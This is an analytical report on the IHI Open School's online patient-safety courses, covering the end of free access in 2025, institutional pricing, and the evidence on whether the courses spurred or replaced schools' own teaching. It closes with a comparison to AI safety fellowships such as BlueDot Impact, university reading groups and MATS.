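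The explanation is plausible, because IHI was still spending money on the courses. Besides the new software, IHI had upgraded the site to meet WCAG AA, a standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. It revised seven of the 13 Basic Certificate courses in July 2025 and plans more revisions in November 2026.

Most of these costs, though, hardly depend on how many students use the site. Revising a course costs the same whether 100 people take it or 100,000. Closing the free accounts would therefore have saved IHI relatively little, and the larger gain would come from schools that started to pay. Before the change, people completed just under 600,000 courses a year. If students completed 500,000 of these and took seven each, there were about 71,000 students a year, who would bring in about $1.8 million at $25 each. The real figure could be much lower, because some schools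 would stop using the courses and some students would have taken them independently of any school.

Free accounts also competed with IHI's own group subscriptions. A school that wanted every student to earn the certificate could pay thousands of dollars for a subscription, or have students sign up for free and hand in their certificates. IHI did not mention this competition in its notice, but it told students whose colleges still required the courses that the college would have to buy a group subscription.

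### What schools pay now

The plan for universities and residency programmes costs $25 a user for 12 months. IHI requires at least 10 users, starts subscriptions on the first day of a month, and asks each buyer to certify that it is an institution of higher learning or a residency programme. For smaller groups, the plan is much cheaper than the one it replaced.

| Users | Earlier group plan | Present plan | Reduction |
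|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $4,999 | $1,250 | 75% |
| 100 | $7,499 | $2,500 | 67% |
| 250 | $12,499 | $6,250 | 50% |
| 500 | $18,999 | $12,500 | 34% |

A school with 500 students pays $6,499 a year less than it would have under the earlier plan. But if its students had been using free accounts, the school now pays $12,500 a year instead of nothing. IHI advertised the new plan as costing "a fraction" of the old one, which is true only for schools that were already paying.

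Small programmes can probably absorb the cost. The paediatric residency in Virginia, which gives its online modules to about 13 first-year residents, would pay about $325 a year. Duke's Quality & Innovation Scholars Program would pay $375 for 15 scholars.

The earlier plan included the whole catalogue of more than 30 courses and continuing education credits, whereas the new one began with the 13 certificate courses and no credits. Schools that already subscribed kept the full catalogue until their subscriptions expired. They then had to choose between the new plan and the Full Access plan, which IHI sells mainly to employers.

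A flat yearly price also makes some ways of teaching more expensive than others. Assigning a single lesson costs as much per student as assigning all 13 courses. East Tennessee State University's medical school, which assigned two lessons from each of two safety courses, would pay $25 a student for one to three hours of material. Spreading the courses over several years costs more than teaching them in one. The Scottish nursing school that built 17 courses into a three-year degree would pay $75 a student and still lack some of the courses. Moving the 13 certificate courses into one year would reduce the price to $25.

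IHI has since added a course called CC 101 to the plan, at no extra cost, for group subscriptions that start or renew from 1 June 2026. It teaches clinicians a four-step method for adapting care to a patient's circumstances. IHI tied the addition to a new list of competencies for medical students from the AAMC, the ACGME and the association of osteopathic medical colleges, in which this skill is a basic part of patient care. The course does not count towards the Basic Certificate. Only Full Access groups receive a second new course, DC 101, on climate change and health care's own greenhouse gas emissions.

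Individuals can still subscribe for 12 months without a school. In 2026, IHI listed 38 courses for them and said that scholarships might be available for people in financial hardship. The list does not include QI 301, the course for the coached practicum. A student who buys the fullest individual plan now gets more courses than free accounts offered in their last two years, but not the practicum.

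### How schools responded

There is little public evidence of how many schools subscribed, dropped the requirement or switched to other material. IHI gives the number of completed courses and redeemed credits on the Open School's current front page, but not the number of subscribing institutions. Schools that stopped using the courses are especially hard to find because lecturers rarely announce that they have removed an assignment from a syllabus.

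Some organisations have clearly paid for access or arranged it for their staff. UBC's residents, for example, could get an access code from their health authority in June 2025. In November 2025 a nurses' association in British Columbia posted IHI's (2025) guide to logging in, entering an organisation's code and finding the right set of courses. The association probably had places for its members, but the guide covers several plans and does not show which one they used. IHI's page for the $25 plan quotes Melvin Blanchard of Greater Baltimore Medical Center, who says half of his second-year residents now lead improvement projects. IHI chose the quotation to sell subscriptions, and Blanchard does not say when his programme began paying.

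Some university web pages still advertised free access long after it ended. In January 2026, the University of Tennessee Health Science Center's page *IHI Open School* still said that students could learn "at no charge". In June 2026, Emory's IHI Open School chapter was still inviting members to take free online courses. Emory's own students might have access through a university subscription, but members from colleges without one would have to pay for their own access.

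Schools that taught the subject only through the courses had the most to lose. The Virginia residency had its own workshops and a coach for its projects, so it could have replaced the online lessons with reading or lectures. A programme that only collected certificates would have had to pay, create its own teaching material or stop teaching the subject.

### Poorer countries

IHI offers the plan to institutions "worldwide" at the same price of $25 per student per year, so a nursing school with 200 students would pay $5,000 a year whether it was in Malawi or Massachusetts. IHI's earlier price list for universities mentioned scholarships for financial hardship, but its page for the current plan does not.

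At the university price, access to the courses for the more than 1,000 people in ACQUIRE's programme for health workers in sub-Saharan Africa would cost over $25,000, and IHI might not accept a training scheme for working professionals as a university. Nobody appears to have counted how many students in low-income countries stopped using the courses after May 2025.

The Arabic version depends on an employer in one of the world's richest countries. IHI sells it only to groups, with 13 courses and continuing education credits. A development copy of IHI's website from July 2025 still listed the earlier prices for the Arabic plan. At those prices, a college buying 50 places would have paid about $100 a student, four times the price of the English plan without credits. Development copies often contain old text, so IHI may have been charging something else.

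### Are the chapters still active?

At least one chapter is still active, but IHI's last count is from 2017. Its 2021 anniversary release on Business Wire still mentioned chapters. The Open School's current front page lists subscriptions, courses and subscriber support but not chapters, so a student who starts there would not learn that they exist. IHI may still help chapters in other ways.

Emory's chapter was still recruiting members in June 2026, and UBC's was still part of residents' training a year earlier. Both are at large universities with strong medical schools, so they are a poor guide to other chapters.

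Chapters can still run workshops and games without the courses, but they have lost an easy way to recruit, because a new member could once sign up and start a course the same evening. Faculty advisers have had to pay for access since August 2023. A chapter whose university has not subscribed could buy the minimum of 10 places for $250 a year, if IHI accepted it as a buyer.

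## Did the Open School push schools to teach patient safety, or stand in for their teaching?

The Open School helped a few schools start new teaching and replaced lectures at a few others, but it probably made little difference to how much patient safety American medical schools taught overall. Safety teaching had begun to spread before the Open School launched in September 2008, and accreditors and national reports were already pressing schools to offer more. No published study separates these causes, so the evidence is indirect.

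### What each explanation predicts

The Open School may have led some schools to start or expand their own patient-safety teaching, while others may have relied on it instead of teaching they would otherwise have provided. Still others may have changed at the pace they would have anyway. If the first two responses were equally common, national figures would look as if the Open School had never existed.

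| | Push | Substitution | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of schools' own teaching | Grows faster after 2008 | Grows more slowly after 2008, while assigned modules spread | Keeps its earlier pace, or follows accreditors' rules and national reports |
| Schools with chapters, compared with similar schools without | Start their own teaching sooner | Leave the subject to the chapter and fall behind | No difference |
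| After free access ended in May 2025 | Schools keep the teaching they have built | Schools write classes of their own, or pay for the courses | Schools carry on as before |

Substitution is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what a school would have done without the courses. A nursing school that requires the Basic Certificate and teaches nothing else about patient safety may be using it in place of a class it would have taught, or it may never have planned one. In the second case, the courses replaced nothing, and students got almost 18 hours of teaching they would otherwise have missed.

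For the same reason, a school that dropped the subject when it lost free access would not be good evidence of substitution, because it may never have intended to teach safety itself. A school that responded by writing its own classes would be better evidence, since it apparently could have taught the subject all along.

### Teaching before and after 2008

The share of US medical schools with patient-safety entries in the course database that Kane and colleagues searched rose from zero to 10.4% in the years before the Open School began, a little over two percentage points a year. The share of clerkship directors who reported an explicit safety curriculum rose from a quarter to 45.6% between 2006 and 2012, about 3.4 points a year.

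The second rise is slightly faster, which is consistent with the Open School having pushed schools to teach patient safety. But database entries and directors' answers measure different things, and the first two of the six years came before the launch. Schools also take time to change a curriculum, so a 2012 survey would have captured only the beginning of any effect. *Quality and safety education in medical school*, an article for radiation oncologists, reports that the share has increased since then but that satisfaction with students' competence is still low.

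The share of schools with a patient-safety curriculum nearly doubled between 2006 and 2012, and the free courses were available for most of that time, which makes it less likely that they widely replaced schools' own teaching. But a director whose school assigned IHI's modules could have counted them as a curriculum, so some of the growth may be IHI's teaching rather than the schools' own.

People who worked on the subject described a change that was already under way. Jonathan Finkelstein, a senior adviser to the Open School, told Hostetter in 2010 that things had "changed a lot over the past decade". The Open School had existed for only about the last two years of that decade. He said most places were now aware of quality improvement, but only a minority taught it extensively. According to an official at the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), schools mostly added learning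 goals to existing courses and clerkships instead of creating separate courses.

### Accreditors and national reports

Residencies and medical schools offer a rough natural experiment. The ACGME had required residents to learn to improve care since 1999, while the LCME set no such standard for medical students. The Open School was free to both groups from 2008, but Hostetter found medical schools slower to develop quality improvement curricula and suggested that the lack of an official standard might be the reason. The two later reviews of published courses also found many more for residents than for medical students. If free courses had been the main influence, medical schools and residencies should have moved at a similar pace.

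Besides accreditation, another possible reason for the gap is that residents spend years in one hospital and can see an improvement project through, whereas medical students move on after a few weeks. Even so, accreditation clearly mattered to some programmes. Stewart and colleagues wrote their modules for paediatric residents to meet the ACGME's requirement, and published them in 2016 even though residents could take IHI's courses for free at the time.

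National reports are another likely cause. *Bridging early medical education and health systems improvement*, a 2025 article on training teachers, attributes two decades of rapid change in medical education partly to three Institute of Medicine reports on safety, quality and unequal treatment. *Embracing quality and safety education for the 21st century* credits an American university's new willingness to change its teaching to the Institute of Medicine, IHI and Quality and Safety Education for Nurses, a separate project on nursing curricula. The credit to IHI is for its work on quality in general, not for the Open School.

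IHI influenced teaching at the University of Missouri without the Open School. According to *Background and Foreground*, a study of its teachers, the university began to combine quality improvement with teaching across professions in 2003. *A Complex Adaptive Systems Approach to Health Professions Education Transformation* traces Missouri's strong early focus on safety to the Institute of Medicine's reports and IHI's 100,000 Lives campaign. The university had been developing its curriculum for five years when the Open School began.

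Some universities were also training the specialists that medical schools lacked. Northwestern University started a master's programme in health care quality and patient safety in 2006, and American Medical News reported at least four similar programmes elsewhere by 2010. David Mayer ran the curriculum of one of them at the University of Illinois College of Medicine at Chicago. His campus also had an Open School chapter. When O'Reilly asked him in 2009 why medical schools were changing, he said the urgency of the problem "has been exposed".

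Accreditation and the Open School could also work together. Madigosky and colleagues advised using an accreditor's requirements to win over a dean. When a lecturer did this, the accreditor gave the dean a reason to act and IHI supplied an inexpensive way to do it. The dean might have done nothing without the requirements, or might have met them with a lecture without IHI's courses.

### Schools with chapters

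A survey could find more safety teaching at schools with chapters even if the chapters had not caused it. Suppose 50 of 100 schools have a lecturer who is keen on safety. Of these, 60% get a chapter and the same percentage start a safety course. At the other 50 schools, both figures are 20%. If chapters have no influence on courses, 20 of the 40 schools with chapters would still have a course, compared with 20 of the 60 without.

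In this example, 40 schools have chapters, 30 with a keen lecturer and 10 without. Of these 40 schools, 20 (50%) have a course, compared with 20 (33%) of the 60 schools without chapters, even though the chapters had no effect. To find the real effect, researchers would have to choose schools that were similar before the chapters opened and follow those with and without chapters for several years. IHI knew where its chapters were, and 204 campuses had one by April 2010, but nobody appears to have made this comparison.

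Wendy Madigosky is an example of a keen lecturer. She advised the University of Colorado's chapter, directed a three-year course in its medical school and helped develop the school's safety teaching. In 2012 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation also chose her as a faculty scholar to develop such teaching across professions, according to Madigosky's *IHI Open School releases new guide on integrating quality and safety*. If Colorado's safety teaching grew, her work is a more likely cause than the chapter.

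At Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, students ran a safety programme before the university had an IHI chapter. *Peer-Led Surgical Safety Learning Among Medical Students Using a Novel Story-Based Approach* describes the programme, which began in 2012 and then helped to set up the chapter.

Chapters also close and reopen, which would make survey results harder to interpret. UNT Health Science Center's *Students revive HSC's IHI Open School Chapter* reports that the chapter in Fort Worth, Texas, faded during the pandemic lockdowns until three students revived it and recruited 36 members. By 2022, the university's osteopathic medical school required safety training for all third-year students. IHI describes the school's work in this area as longstanding, so the requirement probably did not depend on the chapter. But the requirement may have influenced Kaiser Permanente's medical school, whose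 lecturers used the Texas school as a model when they designed an elective around IHI's safety certification for professionals.

There are a few convincing cases of the Open School pushing schools to teach patient safety. At the University of British Columbia, the chapter won elective credit only for IHI's courses, but its leaders also designed a practicum with the local health authority, which was new teaching.

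Saranya Kurapati, a student at Loyola University's medical school near Chicago, used what she had learned from the Open School at a student-run free clinic, where a check of about 20 patients with diabetes had found that none had received a foot examination in the past year. She then created an elective in quality improvement for fourth-year students. According to *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers*, she drew heavily on IHI's material and persuaded Chad Whelan, who directed Loyola's hospitalist programme, to teach the course.

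But Kurapati had been involved with IHI and quality improvement before she took the courses, so she might have proposed a similar elective without the Open School. She did say it had taught her how to explain the subject to people she wanted to recruit. Loyola had also not yet added the elective to its permanent curriculum, though she hoped it would.

The evidence from Duke University is less clear. Hostetter reports that medical students worked with faculty on a patient safety class as part of their chapter's activities. The students founded the chapter in January 2009, and by that June IHI Open School already listed a required week-long safety course at Duke. If this was the class they worked on, the faculty must either have moved unusually fast or have started planning it before the chapter existed.

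### "It takes the edge off"

Vineet Arora was the faculty adviser to the chapter at the University of Chicago's Pritzker School of Medicine and the school's assistant dean for curricular innovation. In May 2009 she told O'Reilly that the Open School "takes the edge off of us a little bit" as faculty. She also said it "inspires us to really go forward" and think about what Pritzker should do next.

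The first half of Arora's remark fits the view that the Open School stood in for schools' own teaching, since lecturers who feel that they ought to teach more safety may feel it less strongly once their students can learn it from IHI. The second half fits the view that it pushed schools to teach more. Arora may well have meant both, since a lecturer can be relieved that students have something now and still plan something better. She was speaking only eight months after the launch, so her remark is evidence of what she expected, not of what the programme had done.

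Fifteen months later, IHI staff visited the school. IHI Open School's *What's the University of Chicago* (2010) describes an orientation session on the school's quality and safety track, held for the whole first-year class of about 88 students. The track was one of five areas in which students could choose to do research or a project over their four years. The chapter had helped to design the track and had included IHI's courses in it. Students could also take a ten-week spring elective in which they learned quality improvement tools and set up a project.

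This looks like a case of the Open School pushing a school to teach patient safety, particularly since Caitlin Schaninger, who had led the chapter, had told American Medical News four months earlier that she could not recall any dedicated time for the subject. But the orientation was the only part that every student attended. The other four areas had nothing to do with the Open School, so the school would probably have had a similar scheme anyway. Arora's job was to change the curriculum, and she might have added a quality track without a chapter's help.

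Elsewhere in the same university, lecturers used the courses differently. Students in the graduate programme in health administration and policy had to take two of the Open School's improvement courses as part of a class on health care management. The courses may have replaced two sessions the lecturer would otherwise have prepared, or they may have added material the class would not have covered. The blog post doesn't give enough detail to tell which, and IHI staff wrote it after being guests of the people running the programmes.

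### How many schools relied on the courses?

No survey appears to have counted the schools or residencies that relied on IHI's modules. The closest is a national survey of programmes that train radiation oncologists, who treat cancer with radiation, and the medical physicists who work with them. For *Radiation oncology resident training in patient safety and quality improvement* (2018), Spraker, Nyflot and colleagues emailed the survey to 173 programme directors in January 2017. About a quarter of the radiation oncology directors and just over a third of the medical physics directors replied.

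The directors who replied most often used publications and online modules or guides to build their teaching. Spraker and colleagues name IHI's website as one of several sources of online modules, but give no separate figure for it. These directors may have been more interested in safety than those who didn't reply, since more than half said that people in their departments published or presented research on it.

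The survey suggests how a programme could come to rely too heavily on modules. Sixty per cent of the radiation oncology directors and 90% of the medical physics directors thought their graduates were adequately prepared for safety and improvement work, but in an earlier survey of residents in the two fields, fewer than 40% thought their training adequate. The questions were not identical, and Spraker and colleagues did not examine whether modules contributed to the gap. Still, a completed module is easy to record, and more than a third of the radiation oncology directors said they did not assess whether their teaching worked.

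Madigosky and colleagues come closest to recommending that a school use the courses in place of its own teaching when they suggest that schools short of time and money start with the courses as a stand-alone requirement. But a programme with no time or money to teach patient safety had little teaching for the courses to replace. They also wrote that residencies often use the courses to introduce the subject and leave senior doctors to reinforce the ideas on the wards, though how often those doctors do so is unknown.

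The catalogue of WMed, a medical school in Kalamazoo, Michigan, lists a half-credit, pass/fail elective that consists of Open School modules and a reflection on one well-known article. IHI wrote nearly all the material, so the elective may be standing in for WMed's own teaching, or it may be a course that nobody there would have had time to create from scratch.

Most programmes that have published accounts of their teaching used the Open School courses alongside teaching of their own. The internal medicine residency in Qatar combined them with workshops and projects. *A longitudinal course pilot to improve surgical resident acquisition of quality improvement* (Ahuja, Gorecka and colleagues, 2021) describes a year-long curriculum for surgical residents at Yale that was based on IHI's online programme, with added classes and small-group projects. These accounts are a biased sample, because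 a programme that only collects certificates has little to report.

The clearest documented case of replacement is the paediatric residency in Virginia, which dropped its lectures in favour of IHI's courses in 2015 but then added workshops and more coaching. The programme used IHI's courses for what a website can teach and put its own effort into the rest. Students may lose little when an online lesson replaces a lecture. Cooke, Ironside and Ogrinc (2011), in *Mainstreaming quality and safety*, complained that where schools taught the subject at all, they did so in classes far removed in time and place from patient care. Online lessons are also removed from patient care, but no more so than lectures.

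The more serious worry is that ready-made courses allow schools to go on without trained teachers. *The impact of an innovative curriculum to introduce patient safety*, an article on nursing education, lists too few prepared lecturers and too little time as obstacles to teaching safety. With IHI's courses, a school can work around both shortages and leave them in place. In 2012, four years after the Open School's launch, clerkship directors still commonly named a lack of trained faculty as a barrier. East Carolina University instead used the certificate to train its own lecturers, but it is the only school that the faculty guide describes as requiring this.

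Student leaders can take over some of the work as well. Shah and colleagues estimated that student leaders of the Baylor chapter in Houston spent 8 to 12 hours preparing and running a new workshop, while faculty members spent 2 to 4. Faculty enjoyed advising "without the burden of a large time commitment". This is close to what Arora described. The school required a safety course in the second year, so the chapter was adding to formal teaching. Without the chapter, lecturers might have run some of these workshops themselves, but probably fewer, given how little time they had.

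### After May 2025

The end of free access should have helped show whether schools were using the Open School in place of their own teaching, because they then had to pay, write their own material or drop the subject. But IHI has not said how many institutions bought the new subscription, and no survey since May 2025 appears to cover what schools did.

Just before the change, enough colleges still required the courses for IHI to include advice for their students in its notice, but IHI did not mention whether those colleges also taught the subject themselves. In the same period, *Integrating a quality improvement experiential platform into medical student education* reported that its research team at the University of Florida's student-run clinics was considering a formal course of classes and making the Basic Certificate compulsory for students who wanted to join a project. The paper justified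 the projects by what the AAMC expects of medical schools and what the ACGME would later require of their graduates, so here too accreditors gave a reason to teach and IHI offered a way to do it.

The low price weakens the test. A school with 100 students pays $2,500 a year, less than most universities would spend on a lecturer's time to design, teach and mark a course of nearly 18 hours, so many schools that could teach the subject themselves will pay. The subscription also includes teaching materials, which leaves a school with less of its own to prepare. If researchers could find schools that cancelled the requirement, they would learn more by comparing those schools' 2024 and 2026 syllabuses.

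### What direct work with schools achieved

IHI also tried to change schools' teaching directly. In the 2009–10 academic year, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for IHI to work with medical and nursing schools at six universities: Case Western Reserve, Johns Hopkins, Pennsylvania State, Colorado, Missouri and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio. The foundation's *Retooling Health Professions Education for Quality and Safety* puts the cost at $524,571, or about $87,000 per university.

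The explicit purpose was to change formal curricula. San Antonio's team, for instance, set out to start a safety and improvement course in the standard curriculum for medical and nursing students and to develop a group of lecturers who could keep it going, according to UT System's *Quality and Patient Safety Course for Medical and Nursing Students*. Teams of its students worked on getting hospital staff to wash their hands. Johns Hopkins built a simulated patient visit for practising communication. Missouri paired third-year medical students with nursing students, and each pair assessed patients' risk of falling, taught them how to avoid it and recommended changes.

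Headrick, Barton and colleagues (2012) report in *Results of an effort to integrate quality and safety* that 87% of the new activities brought medical and nursing students together. They counted 1,374 student encounters, while the Macy Foundation reports more than 2,700 students. One student can have several encounters, so there should be more encounters than students. The Foundation seems to have written most of its account while the project was still running, so its figure may include students the schools had not yet taught.

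If the whole grant went on that year's teaching, each encounter cost about $380. That overstates the cost because the schools could reuse the new classes, but it also leaves out whatever they spent themselves. At the $87,000 that one university received, working with all 125 US medical schools and a nursing school beside each would have cost about $11 million. A school with 500 students could buy IHI's courses for seven years with the same $87,000 at today's price.

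Unlike a subscription, the grant paid for new teaching inside the schools, with patients or simulations and a second profession taking part. The Macy Foundation reported that all six universities had changed how they taught. Although the Foundation was describing its own project, this is much stronger evidence that a program pushed schools to teach than the Open School's hundreds of chapters are. The Foundation also called the Open School the "catalyst" for the work, so the two programs were not entirely separate.

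The six universities were unusually promising places to start. Missouri had begun its own programme in 2003, led by Linda Headrick and others, and Madigosky was at Colorado. The grant may have expanded teaching that committed people were already developing, and less enthusiastic schools might have achieved less with the same money.

Even these universities had trouble finding rooms and times when medical and nursing students could meet. Headrick and colleagues also found too few clinical teachers ready to teach improvement and a lack of strong methods for evaluating such programmes. According to CU Connections' *Benefits, challenges of making health care safer and better*, the University of Colorado's report on the study, it was hard to show that the new teaching had improved patient care.

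Funding ended in December 2010, and IHI planned to help the universities keep their new teaching after that. Colorado, at least, was still running its own session on adverse events in 2017 and used PS 105 as preparation.

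## How does the Open School compare with AI safety fellowships?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, according to *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026), a university class page. It includes alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. AI safety fellowships teach the subject or train people to do research in it, outside degree courses. No published work appears to compare these fellowships with the Open School, so the comparison here is this report's own.

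### Why students learn AI safety outside their degrees

Few AI degrees require a course on safety. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (2026), Muzny, Ithier and colleagues gathered the requirements of AI degrees at 569 American universities and colleges, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. In April 2026 they could read the full requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors. They sorted the AI courses into types such as machine learning (systems that learn from data), robotics, and responsible or ethical AI, but had no type for safety. The closest was ethics, which 37.9% of the majors and 24.1% of the minors required, while 77% of the majors required machine learning.

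The survey may have missed some safety teaching. A safety course could have been classed under ethics or "miscellaneous AI", and a lecturer might spend a week on safety in a machine learning course. Muzny and colleagues also postponed studying electives at universities without an AI degree. Still, about six in ten AI majors don't require even an AI ethics course.

One reason, as in medicine, is a lack of faculty. In a Computing Research Association survey on teaching in 2023–24, 95% of respondents named it as the top obstacle to offering more AI courses of any kind. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) also reports that only 34% offered more than two undergraduate AI courses that year. A department that cannot staff a second machine learning course will struggle to find someone to teach AI safety.

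Outside pressure is also weak. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in the field, publishes curriculum guidelines about every ten years. The latest edition recommends 12 hours of AI among the 270 core hours of a computer science degree, up from none in 2013. The core AI topics include search, machine learning, and applications and societal impact, but none has safety in its title. The guidelines are not binding, and Muzny and colleagues found no record of any university applying them to its whole curriculum.

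### BlueDot Impact's online courses

BlueDot Impact is the fellowship provider closest to the Open School in format. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, according to its *About us* page, and now runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes the course BlueDot recommends to newcomers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The course takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. In each of the five units, participants read and write for three hours, then discuss the material on Zoom for two hours with about eight others. An AI safety expert leads the discussion. Those who finish the course receive a certificate.

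Participants have to apply. BlueDot tells applicants "We don't care about your CV" and looks for drive instead, but it doesn't say what share of them it accepts.

BlueDot reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and a total of more than 10,000 by 2026. If the first three figures are yearly rather than cumulative, more than 5,200 people have taken a course since the start of 2025. The total includes governance and biosecurity courses as well as AI safety. BlueDot says both that these people have "taken" its courses and that it has "trained" them, so it is unclear whether the total includes people who dropped out.

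It does not give a completion rate on either page. It lists employers of some former participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not how many work there. Some may have had those jobs already, since the course is partly for people who work in policy, security or engineering.

BlueDot has raised $71 million from donors, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, but its history of the organisation does not name them. It has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects. IHI never gave such grants to Open School students.

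### Reading groups run by students

At some universities, students run their own introductions to the subject. They are the nearest equivalent to Open School chapters.

MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants meet weekly in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants and have no work between meetings. After a self-paced introduction to machine learning, they discuss how fast AI is advancing and then two ways a system can go wrong. In an outer alignment failure, the goal that developers set differs from what they want. In an inner alignment failure, the system learns to pursue something other than the goal they set. Later weeks cover technical safety methods and policy.

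Columbia University's group used a similar format in spring 2025, with dinner at each meeting, according to CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship*. It expected participants to know the basics of machine learning. Because of campus security, only people affiliated with Columbia could join during term, but the remote summer session was open to students from other New York universities and to working professionals. At Harvard, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* took applications for spring 2026 until 4 February. Most past participants were Harvard students or postdoctoral researchers. The Harvard and MIT groups also hold joint workshops, where newcomers have met researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research.

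Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, used to pay many of the students who organise such groups. In 2025 it handed this work to Kairos, a smaller organisation, which combined the funding with mentoring in its Pathfinder Fellowship. In autumn 2025 Kairos supported 65 group organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. Nobody appears to have counted the students who attend the groups or how many stay to the end.

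Students who would like to join an AI safety group often have none nearby. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, write that dozens of top universities could sustain a group but don't have one. Their estimate is believable because it admits a weakness in their own movement. They also call such groups "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent", but they were recruiting founders and had reason to praise the groups.

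### Full-time research at MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) trains researchers and is based mainly in Berkeley, California, and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme of 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute. Each fellow works on a research project, meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and gets help from a research manager. Fellows submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium.

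In one large group of mentors, dozens of researchers pitch projects to the fellows at the start. The fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and they begin their assigned project in the second week.

Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepts them based on a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. About three-quarters of all fellows continue, and the extension accounts for about 60% of the time people spend in the programme.

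Getting into an AI safety fellowship such as MATS takes much longer than signing up for the Open School. Applicants for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 had to write two long answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those applying for technical research who passed that stage had further assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, often after interviews, and MATS paired applicants with mentors based on both sides' preferences. Applicants did not need previous experience in AI safety.

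The best admissions figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026). The analysis is unsigned and hosted on a separate website, but its count of fellows matches MATS's own. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 reached the final stage, and about 120 (5.5% of applicants) received offers. Another 63 were put on a waiting list.

The same analysis casts doubt on how well the selection process finds the best people. Depending on the cohort, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but in three cohorts they were unrelated to mentors' ratings of those admitted. That may be partly because nearly all the fellows had done well on the test, so their scores varied little.

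MATS fellows who start in January 2027 get a $19,200 stipend, plus housing, meals and travel. They also get a computing budget, which MATS put at up to $8,000 a month for non-technical work and up to $16,000 a month for technical work.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts in 2025. About $20 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient's money. Kidd, who helps run MATS, said it then took 100 fellows twice a year, so the gifts averaged roughly $104,000 per fellow. Some of the money may have been for later years, and some paid for extensions.

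MATS reported 446 fellows over its first four years when it recruited for summer 2026, so the summer cohort brought the total to at least 560. It then added an autumn cohort, which began on 28 September, as part of a move to three fellowships a year. GovAI, a research institute, runs a similar but smaller programme in AI governance, with a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025.

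MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd had earlier put the figure at 80% for those who took part before 2025, and said that 10% had founded organisations or teams in the field. The newer figure may be lower only because the most recent alumni are still looking for work. MATS does not explain on its home page what counts as working in the field or how it traced people.

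In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a survey, which an unsigned page on the same separate website summarises. MATS warns there that respondents were probably the more engaged and successful alumni. The summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more, but the table gives 83 to 100% for every cohort, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

Thirty-two alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These were the four most common answers, and the last three have more to do with getting a job than with learning the work.

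These figures don't show how many careers MATS changed, because the fellows were the top 5% or so of people who already wanted to do this work, and some would have found a way into it without the programme. MATS has published no comparable figures for the people it rejected.

### The programmes side by side

The table uses Open School figures from September 2010, the only complete set. A dash marks a missing figure.

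| | Open School | BlueDot Impact | Student reading groups | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17.75 hours for the Basic Certificate | 25 hours for the AGI course | Eight weekly meetings at MIT | 10–12 weeks full time, often followed by 6–12 months |
| Selection | None | Application | Application; mainly the university's own students | Application, tests and mentors' rankings |
| Teaching | Online lessons and quizzes | Reading and live discussion in groups of about eight | Live discussion in small groups | Research with a mentor |
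| Cost to the participant | Free for students until May 2025; schools now pay $25 a year for each | Free | Columbia's group provides dinner | None; stipend of $19,200 |
| Funder | IHI, partly from professionals' subscriptions | Donors | Kairos, for many organisers | Mainly Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures |
| Signed up or applied | 38,000+ registered | – | – | About 2,200 for summer 2026 |
| Started | – | 10,000+ since 2022, in all subjects | – | 120 in summer 2026 |
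| Finished | 9,000 one course; 700 the certificate | – | – | – |
| Later careers | – | List of employers | – | 75% of pre-2026 alumni in the field, by MATS's own count |

IHI had enrolled a million people by 2021, but that figure counts registrations, while BlueDot's 10,000 counts participants. If BlueDot includes everyone who attends a first discussion, IHI has no equivalent figure, because it never said how many registered students opened a lesson. If BlueDot includes only people who finish, its total is close to the 9,000 who completed at least one Open School course in the programme's first two years. BlueDot took more than four years to reach 10,000, but its participants did 25 hours of work, while a single Open School course takes about 80 minutes.

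The Open School's low completion rate also looks different when compared with MATS's admissions. Only 1.8% of those who registered with the Open School had earned a certificate by 2010, and only 5.5% of MATS applicants received an offer. People who were only curious about MATS would mostly have dropped out while applying or been rejected, so they would never have become fellows. But the Open School's students stopped on their own, whereas MATS turned people away.

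A programme that selects its participants will report higher completion rates and better careers than an open one, even if it teaches no better. This selection bias also affected the studies of volunteers in medical schools, but it is more serious here because MATS picks one applicant in 18.

### A course for everyone or places for a few

IHI's lessons cost almost nothing extra per student, so a nursing school could require them for a whole year group. Live discussions need facilitators. If BlueDot ran all its courses like the one on AGI, its 10,000 participants would have needed about 1,250 groups and 12,500 facilitator hours. The same format would have taken nearly 690,000 facilitator hours for the 550,000 students and residents the Open School had reached by 2017.

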